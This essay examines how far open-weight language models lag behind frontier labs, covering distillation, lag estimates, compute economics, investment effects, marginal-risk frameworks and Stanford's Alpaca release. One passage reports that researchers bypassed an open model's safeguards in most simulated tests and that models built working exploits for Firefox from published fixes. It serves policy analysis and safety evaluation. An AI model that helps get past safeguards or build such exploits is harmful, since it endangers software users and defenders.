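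| Case | Frontier lab has the ability | Adequate open base model | Widely available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 24 | 34 | 40 | 16 |
| Copying speeds up tuning | 24 | 34 | 35 | 11 |
| A weaker base model is also enough | 24 | 30 | 31 | 7 |
| An outside idea speeds up only the frontier | 20 | 34 | 40 | 20 |
| An outside idea speeds up everyone | 20 | 30 | 36 | 16 |

When the idea speeds up only the frontier lab, the lag grows to 20 months. The ability exists 4 months sooner and becomes widely available no later, so the only safety benefit of the longer lag is that defenders have more time between the two dates. When the idea speeds up everyone, the lag is unchanged but both dates come 4 months earlier. An estimate of the lag is therefore incomplete without the date when the frontier lab reaches the ability.

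Chip controls mainly lengthen the wait for a base model, while limits on model access mainly lengthen the tuning. Cutting outsiders off from the teacher model would add back 5 months here, or 9 if the teacher had also made a weaker base model sufficient. We can't work out the real figure from the delays at Chinese companies in late 2026, because chip rules and the crackdown on distillation overlapped.

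The model also assumes that nobody can start tuning until the base model is out. A group that collects its data in advance can avoid much of the 6 months without copying, so copying would save it less time.

### Two predictions from 2023

Alpaca's release led Eliezer Yudkowsky to conclude that a company selling access to a model, even through a paid API, is giving away its "business crown jewels to competitors". He described pretraining as expensive but simple, and shaping a model's behaviour as expensive and complicated. He argued that a rival that had paid for its own base model could skip the complicated part by training on the first company's answers. If the company stopped rivals from selling such copies, he expected people to share them over BitTorrent. He thought AI companies would profit only if their advantage didn't depend on their models' capabilities, if they hid the models' inputs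 and outputs from customers, or if they could win lawsuits against imitators.

In the toy model, this is a claim about tuning time, since Yudkowsky assumed that the rival already had a base model. The False Promise study supported him on that point but found that most of the gap remains when the base model is weaker. His conclusion about business looks too strong so far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since May 2025 while showing customers its models' answers. But revenue isn't profit, and the labs now hide their models' original reasoning, a limited version of one of the protections Yudkowsky listed.

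Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, made a broader prediction in a memo he circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, because volunteers and universities were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

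Much of Sernau's argument rested on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. A layer might have a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million. LoRA can represent the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. Sernau pointed out that such additions are easy to share and can be stacked, so one person can add dialogue to another's instruction tuning. He expected this fast, cumulative improvement of small models to outweigh the advantages of size.

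He based his claim that the small models were already close mostly on people's preferences. He wrote that the best were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and cited Koala, whose answers users rated equal to ChatGPT's or better more than half the time. Three weeks after the leak, the False Promise study found that such ratings did not reflect most of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions.

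Sernau also called the labs' control over how people use their models "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. This is true of anything a free model can do. For abilities that only frontier models have, control still works until free models catch up, so its value depends on how long that takes.

### The lag in 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking backwards. If *O*(*t*) is the best open-weight score on date *t*, and *F*(*s*) is the best score of any publicly available proprietary model on an earlier date *s*, then

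$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{\,s : F(s) \ge O(t)\,\}$$

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

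Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates based on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK, have tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

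| Measured by | Date | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
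| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they probably understate the lag for two reasons. First, they count from a proprietary model's public release, although the lab had the ability before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If Fable 5.1 had existed for even three months before its release, the December figure would double. Second, benchmarks can overstate the followers' abilities, since developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

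It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. But they took 6 months, well over half of 8.5, to match GPT-5.2, the other leading model tested from the start of that era. Cloutier and colleagues also measure the time taken to match an era's first models, and the frontier has moved on by then. Epoch AI's general index, which compares open-weight models with the current frontier, shows no decline in the lag between October 2025 and May 2026. For hacking, though, AISI measured a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025.

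The lag matters for safety mainly because defenders can use it to prepare. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated working attacks by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By the end of September, five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which also builds such attacks.

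Five months is enough to find many flaws but may be too short for everyone to install the fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### Why the largest investors stay ahead

Sernau expected cheap methods to erase the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why that need not happen. They write a model's performance as

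$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

where *i* is the money spent on computing for training. The function *f*_h gives the number of operations that money buys, and *f*_a gives the performance a developer can get from those operations. Better chips improve *f*_h and better algorithms improve *f*_a.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money. By the time a small developer can afford last year's best model, the largest investors usually have a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will mostly appear first at the companies that invest the most and then spread.

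We can use their figures to estimate how large the lag should be. The computing needed for ImageNet halved about every 9 months, and the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every 24. Together, these double the value of each dollar every 6.5 months or so. If performance depends only on money and efficiency, a follower that spends less than the leader lags by

$$\text{lag} = 6.5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{i_{\text{leader}}}{i_{\text{follower}}}\right) \text{ months}$$

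A tenfold difference in spending would imply a lag of about 22 months. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, but the measured lags are much shorter.

Distillation could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's weak best guess is that it cuts the computing needed severalfold. If the cut were fourfold, the effective difference in spending would fall to a factor of 2.5 and the predicted lag to about 9 months. This is only a rough check, because image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models and total spending on computing covers far more than training. Followers also copy the leaders' ideas, sometimes knowing little more than that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months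 of its release.

Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap in computing. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI also notes that copying another company's ideas or answers mainly helps a follower catch up, and that the follower needs new ideas of its own to overtake the leader.

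Pilz and colleagues' argument is less reassuring about safety than about business, because a company that stays ahead can keep its customers, but its lead protects the public only if better models can defend against slightly worse ones. That may be true of software, where a stronger model can find flaws first. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it is true of biology, where a very good model might still fail to find a cure for something a weaker model had designed. They also acknowledge that some specialised models could be dangerous without much computing, in which case large companies might not encounter the danger first.

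Risk can also grow unnoticed while the lag stays the same. If open-weight models stay four months behind a frontier that keeps improving, they will eventually pass any fixed level of danger.

### Effects on investment

Copying a frontier model's capabilities could slow frontier development by making it less profitable. In another invented example, a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until an open-weight rival matches it. If copying cuts the lag from 16 months to 11, the developer loses $5 billion of the $16 billion it expected, and it may spend less on the next model.

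By 2026, prices were under real pressure. Open-weight models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted by Axios. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the use of American models rose by two thirds over a period in which the use of Chinese ones tripled. Cloutier and colleagues report fears that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' margins.

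But investment hasn't fallen. Share prices dropped after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but shares in companies that depend on AI infrastructure spending soon recovered. In April 2026, Epoch AI described American data centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Close competition may even push labs to move faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the previous era, though the change could have many causes. So copying could speed up or slow down frontier progress, and there is little sign so far that it has slowed the leaders.

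Labs could also respond by restricting their best models to internal use or to selected customers. That would make the models harder to copy, but outsiders would know less about what frontier models can do.

### Estimating marginal risk

A model that explains how to do something harmful adds little risk if a web search gives the same explanation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework based on this comparison. An analyst first describes the threat and who would carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applies the framework to seven studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete.

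In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. In the case of software vulnerabilities, attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. In the case of sexual images, users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, the results had harmed victims, and the models could run on a phone. As with Alpaca, outsiders used cheap tuning to give a released model an ability that its original developers hadn't built into it.

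The judgement about software is now out of date. It depended on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence, and the attacks on Firefox suggest that they can. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its testing.

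People still disagree about how much open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a well-staffed technology company, which makes it a favourable case for Delangue's argument.

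Judging releases one at a time can let small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point over the model before it. A rule that forbids only increases of more than two points would allow all ten, and together they would add ten points. The rule works better if the baseline stays fixed for a while. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that they left out the possibility of AI systems taking control from people.

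### Stanford's case for releasing Alpaca

In 2023, the Alpaca team (Taori and colleagues) recognised that publishing their recipe would show what was possible and help some people build harmful models, but hoped it would also prompt others to work on defences. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple.

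A rough formula helps to test this:

$$\text{added risk} \approx N \times q \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of people who gain access to the model because of the release, *q* is the fraction who misuse it, and *h* is the harm each of them can do beyond what they could already do. Stanford in effect argued that *N* is small, since anyone who wanted a model like Alpaca could now build one.

That is true of people with the skills, a few hundred dollars and a copy of LLaMA. But far more people can run a finished model than can train one. To take invented numbers, if 2,000 people could follow the recipe and 100,000 could use a download, releasing the weights would give 98,000 more people access to the model, even though it could do nothing new. The real difference was probably large too. Taori and colleagues worried that the online demo would lower the barrier to spam, fraud and disinformation,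 and the same concern applies to the weights.

A better reason to think the risk was low is that *h* was small. Alpaca was a weak model that often got facts wrong, and its base model had already leaked. Stanford's conclusion about this release therefore seems right, but a simple recipe wouldn't justify releasing a much more capable model. Fine-tuning a frontier model can be just as simple, and the dangerous part would be the base model, which anyone using the recipe must already have.

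### Deciding whether to publish a training method

A cheaper way to train models to follow written rules could make them safer, but it could also speed up their development by making them more useful. The projects from 2021 to 2023 often made the same discoveries at nearly the same time. If a safety researcher finds such a method when several other groups are close to it, publishing it may bring it forward by only a few weeks, and keeping it secret achieves about as little.

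The effect of publishing a method depends on whether the frontier labs already use it privately. If they do, publication can't speed them up, but it helps followers and shortens their lag behind the frontier. If they don't, publication may advance the frontier and leave the lag roughly unchanged. The researcher usually can't tell which is true, because the labs say so little about how they train their best models.

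Simultaneous discovery is a much weaker argument for releasing a trained model. Another group may be about to publish the same idea without planning to give everyone a strong model built on it. Released weights also can't be recalled, whereas a researcher who publishes only the paper can release more later. Publishing the method with results on a small model would let others check and use the method while adding few people who could misuse it. The case for releasing a stronger model depends on what people can already download and what researchers could learn from the release.

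Access to weights can greatly benefit safety research. Kapoor and colleagues describe weights as essential for several kinds of research on safety, security and how models work inside. Researchers also need models that stay the same, but companies regularly retire theirs, so earlier experiments can't be repeated. AISI says that some of its own research requires access to weights. Several of the findings about imitation also required this access, including the experiment that retrained only the output layer of LLaMA-2. Researchers sometimes need the training data as well, for instance to find out whether a bias came from it.

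Some of this research could happen without a public release. Pilz and colleagues mention structured access, in which a developer lets independent researchers examine a model under agreed conditions and can later withdraw access. This limits the spread of dangerous abilities, but the developer helps decide who studies its model and which questions they can ask.
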